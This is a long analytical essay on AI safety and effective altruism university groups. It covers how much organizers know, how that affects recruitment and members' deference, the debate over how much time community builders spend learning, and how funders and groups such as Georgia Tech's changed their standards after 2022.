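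Organizers probably had less influence on people's first impressions of AI safety as time went on. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* noted that by August 2023 the mainstream was discussing extinction risk from AI much more than it had in December 2022. A student who came to a meeting after that had probably already read something about it.

### Who leaves and who stays

Williamson thought heavy marketing drives away people who dislike being recruited and keeps people willing to help recruit others. She expected rigorous students to be the hardest to persuade, especially when the organizer did not understand the problems well. The commenter who compared two imaginary group websites had the same worry about whom groups would attract.

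Hawking described the process with two invented students at the first session of an introductory course. Alice has met many people with strange ideas, from communists to cryptocurrency enthusiasts, and expects them to have arguments she can't answer on the spot, so she isn't impressed just because she can't answer these. She disputes some of the assumptions, but the facilitators thank her and carry on as though she had said nothing, and she loses interest. Bob has arrived at university with little idea of what to do with his life. He finds the arguments persuasive and doesn't know how he would tell if they were wrong. He rather hopes they are right, because they offer him important work and a close group of friends. An organizer who wants more committed members will find it easier to spend her time on Bob.

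A commenter called this mere speculation and said one could as easily invent a Cindy and a Dennis, with the sceptic joining the group and the aimless student going to another table. That is true, but Alice has a real counterpart, a friend of Hawking's who took an introductory course at another university. The organizers invited criticism in the first session and were grateful for his, but they gave him no satisfying reply and spent the following sessions building on the claims he had disputed. His experience is so similar to Alice's that Hawking probably based her on him, so we should count the two as one case.

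One commenter objected that Williamson had used "marketing" to cover both pure publicity and the running of courses and talks, and thought most of the harms she described came from publicity. The distinction is useful, since a student can question a facilitator but not a poster. But Hawking's friend lost patience with the course itself, so a course can evidently put people off too. Whether it does will depend partly on how the facilitator handles disagreement. The organizers in this case never came back to his criticism. They could have admitted that they had no answer and looked for one before the next session, which would have taken more diligence but no more expertise.

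Hawking said organizers favour students who agree with them because their goal is to produce "highly engaged" members. Such members are easy to count, so this goal tends to displace all others. James, of the Global Challenges Project, which ran workshops for students, thought lack of time mattered more. Most group leaders he knew had a few hours a week and a lot of university work, and talking to someone who already agrees is easier than talking to someone who doesn't. He had not seen much sign of leaders straining to hit a target, and said most groups were too small and chaotic to optimize for anything. The Alices get less attention on either explanation, but if James is right, changing the target would not help them much.

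#### Technical students

The clearest report about technical students comes from the former head of marketing for Columbia's effective altruism group. One of the group's posters invited students to scan a code and talk about AI. People applied, but talented machine learning students did not.

This observation is about the right kind of student, but it doesn't fit the argument well. The machine learning students didn't come to a meeting, so no organizer could have put them off by answering their objections badly. The former marketing lead thought the group was offering the wrong thing, because ambitious students would rather build skills and careers than sit around having philosophical discussions. The Harvard and MIT organizers, who presented AI safety as an interesting technical problem, had more than 230 applicants. The universities differ too much for a fair comparison, but their result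 is at least compatible with the idea that the Columbia poster was the problem.

If the criticism is right, we would expect someone like Hyvärinen to have left. When she disagreed with friends who were convinced of AI risk, they often sent her links that did not settle the disagreement. When she asked people what a technical term meant, they sometimes found they weren't sure themselves. She often felt that people were only working out whether she was worth persuading, though she thought this was probably unfair to most of them. During the AGI Safety Fundamentals course she caught herself pretending to be more comfortable with the subject than she was, and after each meeting she was relieved that nobody had noticed.

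She stayed despite some poor explanations, and went on helping to run the national group. A friend of hers who did research on algorithms read the same two books, both by leading authors in the field, and decided to keep out of the AI part because he found it too weird. Both were technically able and had doubts, but neither did quite what one would expect from the argument.

Todd recalled that many of the organizers who brought in the most people had done little direct work, which is another difficulty for the critics. If able students reliably left groups run by organizers without object-level experience, these organizers should have done badly. But Todd was counting the people they brought in, while the criticism is about the people they lost. He also said that they put some people off, and nobody knows who those people were or what they would have done.

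#### Policy students

There is much less evidence about policy. Hawking cited a survey in which leaders in effective altruism ranked the skills their movement most lacked, with government and policy expertise first and technical expertise in AI sixth. Hawking suspected that student groups were driving away people with the top-ranked skills. Some organizers introduced the movement by reading a prepared script, or recorded details of private conversations in a contacts database without asking. Hawking found this off-putting and guessed that future government officials would find it equally so.

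That may well be right, since someone planning a career in government has good reason to be careful about which groups she joins. But it is a guess, and it concerns organizers' manners rather than their knowledge. A policy student might equally lose interest because an organizer knows a lot about neural networks but has never thought about who would be liable when an AI system causes an accident. No student of law, politics or economics appears to have published an account of leaving an AI safety group for that reason.

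Losing policy students could matter even if few of them would have joined. In Hawking's view, one person working on AI safety is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who think it sounds important but would not change careers for it. Hawking was unsure whether the same holds in government, where a hundred civil servants who have seriously considered the ideas, and will answer the phone, might be worth more than one devoted member. If so, an organizer who leaves a future civil servant thinking AI safety is silly has lost something that membership figures don't measure.

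### Whether members defer

Deferring means adopting a belief because someone else holds it, without assessing the reasons. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, the former president of Columbia's EA group describes the last session of an introductory course he led. He asked the five participants which problem they thought most pressing. Two chose global health, two chose AI safety, and one chose climate change. The two who chose AI safety had no background in AI, and he later took this as a sign that they had accepted the conclusion on weak grounds. At the time, he encouraged them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

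Several readers thought this was poor evidence of deference. Only two of the five agreed with him, and people routinely decide that climate change is the most important problem without having studied climate science. One reader suggested testing instead whether someone can explain her reasons in her own words or only repeats phrases she has heard. The story is better evidence of how he chose whom to help. He gave his time to the two who agreed with him and not to the other three, as Hawking and James both predicted.

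His account of his own experience is more convincing. At the retreat in San Francisco, almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He knew he shouldn't let each conversation move him much, but he had no time between conversations to read the arguments on the other side, and by the end of the retreat he agreed with them. Afterwards people in the movement rewarded him for saying so, and when he later changed his mind he had to justify himself. Another student, from a different university, replied with an almost identical story, and had left the group there because the other members would not engage with criticisms of AI safety.

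Others, however, remembered senior people pressing them for reasons and raising counterarguments when they said they were worried about AI. One commenter thought both accounts could be true, because experienced people question those who agree with them, while group leaders and fellow students don't. This would support the critics, since it suggests that members defer more when the people around them know less.

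Depth could also be a drawback, because an organizer who can answer every objection may be harder to disagree with than one who visibly struggles. A second-year student who loses five arguments in a row to a doctoral student will probably conclude that he is right, even though she has learned only that he has had the arguments before. Hawking advised organizers to assume that people find them more authoritative than they realize, and this advice applies most to the organizers with the most expertise.

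Deferring isn't always a mistake, either. In *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, Nanda is not very persuaded that people need their own opinions to be right. He finds it fairly easy to identify people who are smarter than he is and have thought about a problem for longer, and on biosecurity he is happy to believe what such a person believes. One reason he gives for forming views anyway is that it is good for the community's thinking. His case for deferring supports a student who defers to an expert much more strongly than one who defers to another student repeating what he heard at a retreat.

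Hyvärinen's group had a similar problem, but in the other direction. One member told her they now took AI risk less seriously because she knew about AI and didn't seem to think the risk was important. She was avoiding the question at the time. The member had a sensible reason to trust her, since she did know about machine learning, but had adopted an opinion that Hyvärinen had never really formed. She decided to read the books partly because people were listening to her hesitant remarks.

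*Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes how deference can happen in an AI safety reading group. Participants skim the readings and go along with the facilitator. They sense that they are supposed to agree with the arguments for taking AI risk seriously, so they hesitate to disagree. Some notice their confusion but go home believing the conclusion anyway. The post says these things may happen, without saying how often, and lists reasons the worry could be overrated. One is that people might do useful work without understanding for themselves why AI safety matters.

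A group may also end up with uniform opinions without anyone deferring. The former Columbia president suspected that he was overestimating the influence of facilitators, and that people who became deeply involved already saw the world in a way that suited effective altruism. When Hyvärinen asked her convinced friends what they had read before they were convinced, they most often answered that they had started reading because they had always thought AI risk was important and interesting. From outside, such a group would look the same as one whose members had copied their organizer.

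### From members to more organizers

Members who defer tend to do what the group recommends, so they will become organizers only if the group recommends organizing. The former Columbia president calls the groups he knew best factories for producing people who care about reducing existential risks, and he concedes that some well-known groups may be excellent at producing competent people who prioritize AI safety. He does not describe groups that mainly produced organizers. If the people they produce do research, they may have poorly examined beliefs, but the group is not in the meta trap. His own path from an introductory course to a retreat for group builders to the presidency fits the critics' account much better, though he resigned a year later.

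Hawking expected community builders to produce other community builders who liked their methods, and methods that are quick to learn to spread fastest. In Hawking's example, a method of organizing produces ten highly engaged members a year, two of whom can follow in the organizer's footsteps. Suppose that each organizer works for one year and the two successors then take over, each producing ten members of their own:

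| Year | Organizers | New members | Of whom become organizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 40 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 160 | 32 |

After five years, 32 organizers trained in the same method are ready to take over, so if the method repels people like Alice, it will do so in 32 places. Because the numbers double each year, about half of the members at any time will have joined within the past year, so most of the people a newcomer meets will be fairly new themselves. Wildeford warned about recruits mostly becoming recruiters, but the method spreads very quickly without that happening, since four out of five members do something other than organize. For most recruits to become recruiters, the figure would have to be closer to Williamson's guess that 70% of the most promising members become organizers, and there is no data behind that guess.

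New groups need some recruits to become organizers. One commenter on Williamson's post thought that a group needed at least three seriously committed people before its members could concentrate on teaching one another, and that it might have to market itself heavily to find them. Another suggested that marketing should aim to gather a solid core of members, after which the group can stop prioritizing it. It is therefore normal for the best members of a group to all help run it in its first year, but this would be more worrying in its third. The published accounts rarely give enough detail to tell these cases apart.

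Groups can also be set up to avoid the problem. An organizer at the University of Waterloo in Canada replied to the former Columbia president that none of his criticisms applied to the Waterloo group. It ran no introductory course and paid nobody. It helped students with projects, such as a cheap air purifier and a website that gives advice on donations, whether or not they considered themselves effective altruists. The organizer thought "Columbia EA Needs Fixing" would have been a more accurate title for the post.

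### Which steps people have observed

There is decent evidence that some organizers were familiar with the ideas but not fluent in them. It includes a first-person account and the experience of a team that interviewed applicants from many universities. A handful of people also reported directly that members defer to others, but they could not show that better-informed organizers would have prevented this. People have seen newcomers reject effective altruism on a first impression, but often the organizers those newcomers met had little to do with it.

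The claim that able students leave because organizers cannot answer them is plausible but has little evidence behind it. One student's experience in one course fits it well, but the Columbia poster's case has a better explanation, and the only support for the claim about policy students is Hawking's guess. It is also plausible that groups then produce more organizers, but the only figures offered were guesses and an invented example. Nearly all of these observations come from effective altruism groups, so applying even the better-supported steps to AI safety groups requires some inference.

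The evidence is weakest about the people who left. Organizers can watch the members who stay, but a student who comes to one meeting and never returns seldom explains why, and if asked, she may give whatever answer ends the conversation soonest. Hawking suggested offering pizza to people who had dropped out of introductory courses in exchange for their honest opinions. This would have been inexpensive, but no group seems to have published the results of trying it.

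## How much an organizer needs to know

In *Community Builders Spend Too Much Time Community Building* (2022), Williamson asked student organizers to spend at least half of their effective altruism time learning. The next day, Owen Cotton-Barratt posted an argument on the same forum about community builders in general, including professionals. Several full-time community builders replied, and some said what share of their time they spent understanding object-level work. They were discussing effective altruism as a whole but took many of their examples from AI safety.

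### One camp or two

Cotton-Barratt objected to the idea that everyone in a movement should join one of two camps, either doing direct work (his name for object-level work) or recruiting people for it. He could see the appeal, since specialists are usually better at their jobs than people who do a bit of everything. But he thought direct work was too complicated for people who spend their time among other recruiters to know what it needs. Knowing more about it, he thought, would usually make community building noticeably better and would sometimes determine whether it did good or harm.

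He had no objection to specialized jobs, as long as the people in them did not talk almost entirely to each other. To show what knowledge of direct work can add, he named three works that had been especially good at interesting people in the movement's ideas: the book *The Precipice*, the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and the blog *Cold Takes*. All three authors had studied the problems in depth. These examples are suggestive, but they leave out knowledgeable authors whom few people read, and writing a good book is different from running a good club.

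As a very rough rule, he suggested that community builders spend at least 20% of their time trying to understand what direct work needs, and probably more early in their careers. Doing direct work, reading about it, and talking to the people who do it would all count. They could spend a day a week on this, ten weeks a year, or one year in five, but he would not leave longer gaps because knowledge goes out of date. He admitted that the number was a guess. He would find 12% or 30% plausible, and would be sceptical of 2% or 80%.

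Ten weeks a year is about the length of a summer research project, so a student who gets a placement every summer can follow the rule without giving up any time during term.

Cotton-Barratt thinks organizers should spend at least 20% of their time learning. Williamson's figure is higher, and he would say that an organizer who spends the other 80% on marketing is doing far too much of it. When a commenter noticed the gap between the two figures, Cotton-Barratt replied that his was only a minimum. He thought spending more than half on learning was very reasonable for students but a bit too much for people later in their careers.

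The rule did not cover organizations that teach a general skill, or communities that aren't meant to produce direct work, such as a club for AI researchers who like science fiction. It also did not cover professionals who help with community building without deciding what kind is needed.

### The replies from Zabel and Todd

Claire Zabel, who made community-building grants at Open Philanthropy, had come to agree with the argument less than she once did. She thought that people who build a community by talking to others benefit from, and may even need, a much better understanding of the work than their listeners have. But she put her own time for learning about AI safety research at 5 to 10%, because further details almost never changed her decisions. When she asked safety researchers whom they wanted to hire, they gave much the same answer every year. They wanted very able, hardworking people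 who understood the team's goals and were extremely good at a subject like mathematics or computer science. Small differences between research agendas did not change whom she should try to recruit.

She had tested this on herself to some extent. She had spent a few years working on Open Philanthropy's biosecurity strategy and had formed detailed views, but had never gone as deep on AI. For AI she relied on people she trusted and caught up with them every six months or so. She did not find that having her own views on biosecurity had helped her make community-building decisions much more than relying on trusted people would have. This is one person's comparison of two subjects, and a grantmaker may not find out which of her decisions would have been better if she had known more.

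Early in her job, Zabel had found it very useful to spend a lot of time comparing the world's problems, learning the basics of each and working out whom to trust. She guessed that most people who skip this are making an important mistake. She also thought she might be absorbing more than she realized from friends who did direct work. Cotton-Barratt said that without such friends he would worry more about a figure of 5 to 10%, and he doubted that her approach would suit people with less access to good researchers, a group that includes most student organizers.

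Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed with much of Zabel's reply. He found it very useful to spend 3 to 5% of his time talking to leading people in direct work, and thought he had mistakenly done too little of it after the pandemic stopped him going to conferences. But he preferred to learn things when he needed them. If he wanted to write about biosecurity, he would learn about it while writing, which seemed more efficient than first working at a biosecurity company for a few years.

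His main objection was the loss of focus. In his experience, people on a larger team have only 30 to 60% of their time free for their top priority, and senior staff are at the lower end. If a side project takes 20 percentage points of that, someone who had 60% loses a third of their time for the top priority, and someone who had 30% loses two thirds.

This calculation assumes that the learning takes no time away from meetings or email and does nothing for the top priority. Cotton-Barratt's 20% included learning on the job, and Todd later explained that his 3 to 5% covered only meetings and conferences. Many of Todd's colleagues had to learn about direct work to write an article or interview a guest, and he guessed that many of them spent more than 20% of their time on it in total. So their views were closer than their figures suggest, and Cotton-Barratt agreed that there were better options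 than asking professionals to put a fifth of their time into direct work.

### What doubling an organizer's knowledge is worth

Cotton-Barratt's gut feeling was that if 80,000 Hours could double its knowledge of object-level priorities without spending any time on it, its impact would rise by about 30%. He gave this as a reason to think 3 to 5% was slightly too little.

Todd had expected a bigger number. He thought spending 10% of the organization's time to gain 30% was only a so-so use of attention, and that managers should seek larger gains, such as tripling a programme as fast as possible. He had supposed the worry was about missing a few exceptional people, which might mean losing 90% of the long-term impact. Cotton-Barratt thought a loss that large was unlikely. He called 30% a conservative guess for 80,000 Hours, and said the gain from doubling would vary by activity between 20% and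 100%.

Suppose that spending 10% of everyone's time did produce a doubling. The organization would do 0.9 times as much work, 1.3 times as well, and come out about 17% ahead. But Todd's point about focus can turn this gain into a loss. If a manager has 30% of her time free for her top priority and takes all 10 points from it, she does two thirds as much work on it, 1.3 times as well, and ends up about 13% behind. With 60% free, she would still gain about 8%. Neither of them said how long a doubling would take.

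The guesses about doubling can also be used to estimate how much time an organizer should spend learning, though nobody in the exchange did this. In a simple model, she spends a share *s* of her time learning and the rest organizing. Her knowledge is proportional to *s*, and each doubling of it improves her organizing by the same fraction *g*. What she achieves is then proportional to (1 − *s*) × *s*ᵃ, where *a* is the base-2 logarithm of 1 + *g*. This is highest when *s* = *a* / (1 + *a*).

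| Gain from doubling her knowledge | Best share of time for learning |
|---|---|
| 4% | 5% |
| 8% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 30% | 27% |
| 100% | 50% |

Cotton-Barratt's 20% rule matches the bottom of his range. Zabel's 5 to 10% would be right for someone whose work improves by only 4 to 8% when their knowledge doubles, which is plausible for a grantmaker who already has years of background. In the model, they disagree about how much extra knowledge improves the work.

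The model is crude, mainly because people don't forget everything they learned last year. It also treats every doubling of knowledge as equally good, though a beginner can double hers much faster than an expert. Doubling 20 hours of reading about AI safety takes only 20 more hours, while doubling 2,000 hours of study takes about another year of full-time work. So even people who disagree about the steady share of time to spend learning can agree that a new organizer should learn a lot at the start. One commenter proposed about six months of intensive object-level work for new community builders and thought 20% might be a decent share after that. The manager of the Centre for Effective Altruism's community-building grants suggested about 10% for self-development, and more for people new to effective altruism.

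### Six roles

Cotton-Barratt and one commenter disagreed about how many people qualify for the exemption for staff who don't decide anything. The commenter thought that between 25 and 70% of people in community building weren't trying to decide what kind of work needed to happen. Cotton-Barratt thought that more than 90% of the roles normally called community building involve such decisions to a significant extent. He had meant to exempt caterers, lawyers and programmers who don't choose what to build. By the end of the exchange, he was inclined to say that the share of time should depend on how high-level someone's decisions are.

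#### Caterer

A caterer at an AI safety retreat needs no expertise in AI safety, because the organizer can tell her how many people are coming and what they don't eat. The person who writes the guest list does need context, because she has to know who would benefit from meeting whom.

#### Forum engineer

JP Addison built the current version of the Effective Altruism Forum, where this discussion took place. He wanted to see people work on AI risk more than on any other object-level problem, but he didn't think it was obvious that he should have spent a fifth of his own time on it. Even if he had, his job would still have looked radically different from an alignment researcher's. He thought two groups that different could hardly be called a single camp. But he agreed that many community builders should learn much more about the details of object-level problems.

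Cotton-Barratt replied that somebody has to make sure the software serves the needs of direct work, but it doesn't have to be the engineer. She can study those needs herself or take directions from someone who has. This seems right for an engineer with a well-informed boss. But Oliver Habryka, who ran the related forum LessWrong, thought that nobody else at the Centre for Effective Altruism had enough context to judge the effects of the Forum's features. If so, its engineers had nobody to take directions from. One of Habryka's colleagues thought that if they failed to make LessWrong matter a great deal, the main reason might be that they had never been an alignment researcher, though they conceded that LessWrong focuses on alignment much more than the Effective Altruism Forum does.

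An engineer needs context to decide whether a site's front page should favour research or newcomers' questions, but not if they only fix the search box. If the site is mainly about AI safety, whoever makes the front-page decision should probably be fluent in the subject.

Ben West, named as the Forum's manager in the job advertisement *Help us make this Forum better*, asked Habryka what object-level work would do for him. He had spent a week on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. He asked whether that week had made him or the Forum more useful and, if not, whether he would have needed to spend a month on it or be good enough to win one of the prizes offered for solutions.

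Habryka guessed that engaging with technical problems in AI safety would help West as an organizer, though he didn't think the benefit was guaranteed. His own opinions on these problems affected many of his decisions about the community, and he expected the same to be true of West. West was less sure, because he often read technical papers on flights and this mainly helped him make better TikTok videos about obscure theorems. He suggested that the useful skill might be explaining what is holding the research back, rather than finding the flaw in a proof.

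Cotton-Barratt thought the week would have helped a little, and that such weeks would add up over several years. But he expected West to get more from spending half the week on the problem and half talking to people about whether solving it would help, what progress would look like and who would be good at it. Doing well enough to win a prize would be practice, since other researchers would have judged the work. Cotton-Barratt's recommendation is closer to context with some fluency, which is more useful to a forum manager.

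#### Reading-group facilitator

Cotton-Barratt counted how to run an introductory course from week to week as a real decision. He could accept less than 20% for the person making it, but would not be very happy with less than 10%.

These percentages are too small for a student organizer. 20% of a full-time professional's week is a whole day, but for a student who organizes ten hours a week, 10% is one hour and 20% is two. The usual course asks participants to read for about two and a half hours a week, so a facilitator who is new to the material would have less time for it than the participants. Student organizers therefore need a minimum number of hours, or a simple check that they have done the readings and can discuss them.

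Zabel's test, that a person should understand the subject much better than her listeners, is more useful here. A facilitator can meet this test with second-year students who have never studied AI by becoming fluent in the course readings. With doctoral students in machine learning, she might need practice, and even then they may know more than she does about part of the material. The Harvard and MIT organizers avoided much of this problem by recruiting doctoral students to lead most of their groups.

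#### Group president

The president of a student group needs context on both technical and policy work, because members will ask her what to do next. She can leave the technical explanations to a fluent facilitator if she has one. In a group of three, she is probably also the facilitator, so she has to be fluent herself.

How much an organizer needs to know also depends on her members' level. A commenter on *Community Builders Spend Too Much Time Community Building*, who had run a biosecurity group, suggested that newcomers read the basic papers together, more advanced beginners get feedback on their ideas, and experts present their projects to each other. The more advanced beginners probably need the most from an organizer, since somebody has to tell them whether their ideas are any good. Experts can judge each other's ideas, so their organizer mostly has to book the room and invite the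 right people.

#### Research manager

According to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), managers of technical researchers help them stay focused and productive. A manager can do a fair amount of this without having published anything, but she has to know the subject well enough to tell whether a researcher is stuck on a hard problem or just avoiding it. If she also decides which projects continue, research experience becomes much more valuable. 80,000 Hours notes that a skilled researcher who moves into management can use her judgment to shape dozens of projects instead of running one.

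#### Grantmaker

Zabel's experience suggests that even a grantmaker, who spends more money than anyone else here, needs a good grounding and reliable people to ask, but doesn't have to follow every new paper. Cotton-Barratt's strongest reply was that Zabel had asked researchers a fairly easy question. They can describe a good hire, but a grantmaker may also have to recognize people who could start a new research team, or notice a kind of work that nobody is funding. Those decisions require a better understanding of how different projects fit together.

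A grantmaker has more time than a facilitator. She can usually phone three researchers before she decides, while a facilitator has to answer an objection within a few seconds. This is a problem for the idea that people who make higher-level decisions should be required to learn more. A grantmaker's mistakes are more serious, but she can get much of the knowledge she needs from others. A facilitator must already know the material, even though her decisions are much smaller.

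### Ways to require knowledge

Complaints about unanswered objections, such as those in *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, are a reason to set some requirements for organizers before they start or while they work. Funders and groups could do this in several ways, each with drawbacks.

#### A share of time

This is the simplest requirement, and an organizer can meet it without leaving her job. Its main drawback is the loss of focus that Todd described. It is also hard for anyone else to check, and hours are a poor measure of what someone has learned. A group could instead ask organizers to explain an argument and answer objections to it, as the Centre for Effective Altruism did in its interviews. That takes more effort than counting hours, but it tests what they have learned.

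#### Practice before organizing

Todd liked the idea of people working in an object-level area for a few years before going into community building. They would bring experience and would know whether they preferred direct work. 80,000 Hours says it is generally easier to move from direct work into field-building than the reverse, so this order also leaves them with more options.

Requiring organizers to do research first is reasonable for professionals, but a university group could hardly keep running under that rule. A student who spent a few years on research first would have graduated, and one who spent six months would have used much of her time at university. Research placements are also scarce, so the rule would exclude people who had tried and failed to get one. Todd did not think it was obvious that he should favour object-level experience much more when hiring, since experience of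 operations, writing or giving talks was valuable too.

#### Moving between jobs

Cotton-Barratt hoped that more people would move back and forth between community building and direct work during their careers. Todd thought this was reasonable but less obviously a good idea than starting with direct work. Alternating works better in some jobs than others, because someone who leaves technical research may find it hard to return. Knowledge also becomes outdated, and in AI safety one year of direct work in every five is probably not enough to keep up, since someone who last did research in 2021 stopped before ChatGPT came out.

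One commenter saw a different danger in a permanent class of professional community builders. He thought they could come to control who joins the movement and push it toward one side in politics, as he believed human resources departments had done in some companies. He supported this only with analogies, but moving people between jobs would reduce the risk if it exists.

#### Expert advisers

An organizer can also ask people who know more. Zabel's six-monthly conversations show that this can work, at least for someone with good contacts. It takes the organizer little effort, but it uses researchers' time. She also needs to know enough to choose her advisers well, which Zabel had spent much of her early time learning to do. When experts disagree, a person who relies on them has little basis for choosing between them.

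Student organizers may have more advisers nearby than they realize. A psychology professor who had taught a course on effective altruism three times told Williamson's readers that student organizers should be less shy about approaching staff like him. Universities expect professors to do some service work, and he said that most professors he knew who were open to effective altruism would rather help a student group than sit on a committee. A machine learning professor might know very little about AI safety but could still correct an organizer's explanation of a neural network.

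#### The cost in research

A stricter requirement is more likely to select students who could be doing research. In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, a rule that only people with research experience may organize would put Ana in charge and reduce their total from 16 to 10. The rule would raise the total above 16 only if Ana's knowledge made her organizing worth more than 14, instead of 8.

In 2022 a commenter worried that a plan for an AI safety group might delay the people who were furthest along, since the students running it would presumably be preparing for careers in the field. The commenter thought the field needed to turn interested people into useful researchers more than it needed to get more people interested.

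One reply, close to Williamson's remedy, was that organizers could learn alongside their members. Another was that quite a few people wanted to help with AI safety but didn't think they were suited to direct work, so they would give up little by organizing. Some of them may have been underconfident, in which case the field would lose research they could have done, without anyone noticing.

A third person suggested measuring the trade in quality-adjusted years of safety research, and warned that a student who organizes for a year loses her last year of research, not her first. Suppose she would produce 0.2 units in her first year, 0.6 in her second and 1 in every year after that, until a fixed stopping date. Organizing for a year would only delay her weak first year, but it would remove one of her full-value years at the end. The organizing therefore has to be worth at least 1 unit, five times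 what she would have produced that year if she had started research at once. The same person thought that exceptionally promising students were unlikely to make up this loss by organizing, but that many others at a top university could.

Even so, organizers who also do research can achieve more per hour, because they can explain the field better. The most practical answer was to have enough organizers. By spring 2022, MIT's effective altruism group had finally found enough that one student who really didn't want to organize could concentrate on his own learning.

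### The standard 80,000 Hours set in 2026

By 2026, 80,000 Hours was telling readers that they needed no specific experience or credentials to become field-builders, but did need what it calls technical fluency. This means understanding the basics of AI safety without having to be an engineer or an expert on any one topic. It considers this fluency especially important in research management and curriculum design. Going beyond the basics is better still, because technical skills make it easier to reach technical people. It also advises field-builders to follow recent developments and recommends two newsletters for doing so.

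In the grades used here, this standard is more than context but not quite fluency, because a person can understand the basics and read the news every week but still be unable to answer a machine learning student who objects to an argument. The guide doesn't specify a share of time or a test, so applicants and employers have to decide for themselves what counts as the basics. Todd is credited in the guide for comments on drafts, and the standard is close to the one he argued for in 2022.

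How much an organizer needs to know depends partly on how easily a bad introduction puts people off. 80,000 Hours thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression, and that even a mediocre introduction often makes them curious, though it concedes that people who don't get involved are hard to survey. It also says the most capable people in an audience may be the easiest to discourage, because they often have high standards and good alternatives. An organizer who knows only the basics may therefore do well with most of a class but lose the few students who could have become researchers.

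## How groups and their organizers changed after 2022

Suppose a group keeps losing machine learning students because nobody in it can answer their objections. It could look for an organizer who already knows the subject, teach its current organizer, or change its activities so that whoever runs them learns the subject, for example by managing a research project. In each case newcomers would meet a better-informed person, so an outsider could easily mistake one change for another.

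Groups and funders tried all of these approaches after 2022. But nobody appears to have published a dataset of organizers' backgrounds for 2022 or later, so we can't say how many organizers who weren't fluent in AI safety were replaced by organizers who were. The evidence is funders' criteria, job notices and a few groups' reports on themselves, mostly from 2024 to 2026. Groups that write such reports are probably better run than most.

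### A machine learning club as the model

The former head of marketing for Columbia's effective altruism group made an early proposal after his poster had failed to interest talented machine learning students. He thought AI safety groups should imitate ML at Berkeley, a student club with about 50 members who each spent 15 hours a week on courses and projects. The club paid nobody, including its organizers, and admitted only about 7% of applicants. He thought students wanted to join because the projects often turned into published papers and because ambitious people like working with each other.

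A club like this could produce well-informed organizers without testing anyone's knowledge. If its organizers also work on its projects, some will publish research, which counts as practice. He suggested that AI safety groups ask graduate students to supervise projects, run deep learning courses, and let many people try research instead of guessing who would be good at it. Field-builders at the University of Southern California were already trying a curriculum full of technical projects, and attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds in their first semester.

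An Oxford organizer warned that because so many machine learning students want research projects, a group offering them at the start might fill up with people who mainly want to make AI more capable, and would then be training them. The Oxford group therefore ran its projects after a round of the reading course. The proponent of early projects replied that groups could instead require a research training programme, with papers to read and code to write, and use it to judge how much each participant cared about safety before admitting anyone to a project. He also expected the club's atmosphere to help a lot if members often talked about AI risk and invited safety researchers to dinner.

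Organizers would learn more about a student from a training programme than from an application form. But students have a reason to exaggerate their concern about safety if they know that a place on a project depends on it. The group also needs someone who can teach the programme, which is a problem if its organizers lack technical knowledge.

Most organizers still did not support the proposal in August 2024, when about 15 of them voted on a list of claims at a workshop. According to *AI safety university organizing*, they opposed hands-on work such as coding in introductory courses by 7 votes to 2.5. They also voted 9 to 3 against choosing participants for talent over motivation, and only 7 to 5 in favour of research projects as a next step after the introductory course. The straw poll was small, but the organizers' views were closer to the Oxford group's than to the Berkeley club's.

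### What funders asked for

By August 2022, Open Philanthropy, the main funder of organizers, wanted them to know their subject. That month Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, who worked on its student programmes, explained whom they wanted to fund. One of Bergal's four main criteria was that organizers understand their group's topic well, or at least be aware of what they didn't understand. She was less enthusiastic about ambitious organizers who understood the content poorly, because they could misrepresent important ideas to more people.

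Bergal relaxed this requirement for organizers who mostly did operational work away from students, and for those whose group had another core organizer who understood the subject and wanted them there. She was also more lenient with groups far from the movement's hubs, where a better organizer was unlikely to turn up in the next few years. By then Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly, or 60%.

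Kairos took over the funding of most AI safety groups in 2025 and combined it with mentoring in the Pathfinder Fellowship. In late 2025, *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship* required applicants to have "enough knowledge of the field to explain core AI risk concerns to a beginner". As written, this is a lower standard than a strong understanding, and closer to context than to fluency.

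The standard for organizers probably changed little in practice. In 2022, applicants could have gaps in their knowledge if they were aware of them. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* later said its standard would be broadly similar to Open Philanthropy's, with slightly different criteria. Neither funder required research experience.

According to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026), the application takes about an hour and consists of written answers and recorded answers to two short questions. Kairos makes most decisions without a call. A recording can show whether someone explains things clearly, but nobody can interrupt it with a counterargument, as the Centre for Effective Altruism did in its interviews. Each organizer has to apply individually, so one well-informed founder can't get the whole team into the programme.

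Open Philanthropy started to pay more for expertise. An earlier, undated description of its organizer fellowship included no supplement for technical knowledge. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was offering full-time organizers in the United States a baseline of $5,500 to $7,000 a month, and up to 25% more for organizing that required particular technical expertise, for a maximum of $8,750 a month.

Kairos then stopped paying most students for their time and now offers stipends only to selected graduate students. This favours people who have already specialized, though it may discourage some knowledgeable undergraduates who can't afford to work unpaid.

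### Georgia Tech's division of labour

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative changed more visibly than the funders' criteria did. In its report on 2024–25, the group advised others to choose facilitators who knew a lot about AI safety and were good with people, since participants in its course had said these traits were the most useful. It thought a stipend was worth offering to attract such facilitators. The group needed many of them because it had received more than 160 applications that year and run 16 sections of six to eight students.

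Better facilitators don't necessarily make organizers better informed. More than 90% of the group's organizers and engaged members had taken its introductory course, but fewer than 20% of the people who took the course became engaged. The course met for 90 minutes a week for six weeks, so a new organizer might have had only nine hours of discussion plus the readings, which is enough to understand the context but seldom enough to become fluent in the subject.

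Until the spring of 2025, only the group's most involved members did technical or policy research, and most of them were organizers. So at least some organizers were gaining research practice, although the report doesn't give their number or describe how other researchers judged the work.

The group still recruited widely. Each semester it invited promising graduates of the course to become organizers, so that its capacity would snowball. This resembles the growth that worried Hawking, but the recruits had at least finished a course, and the group had more knowledgeable teachers.

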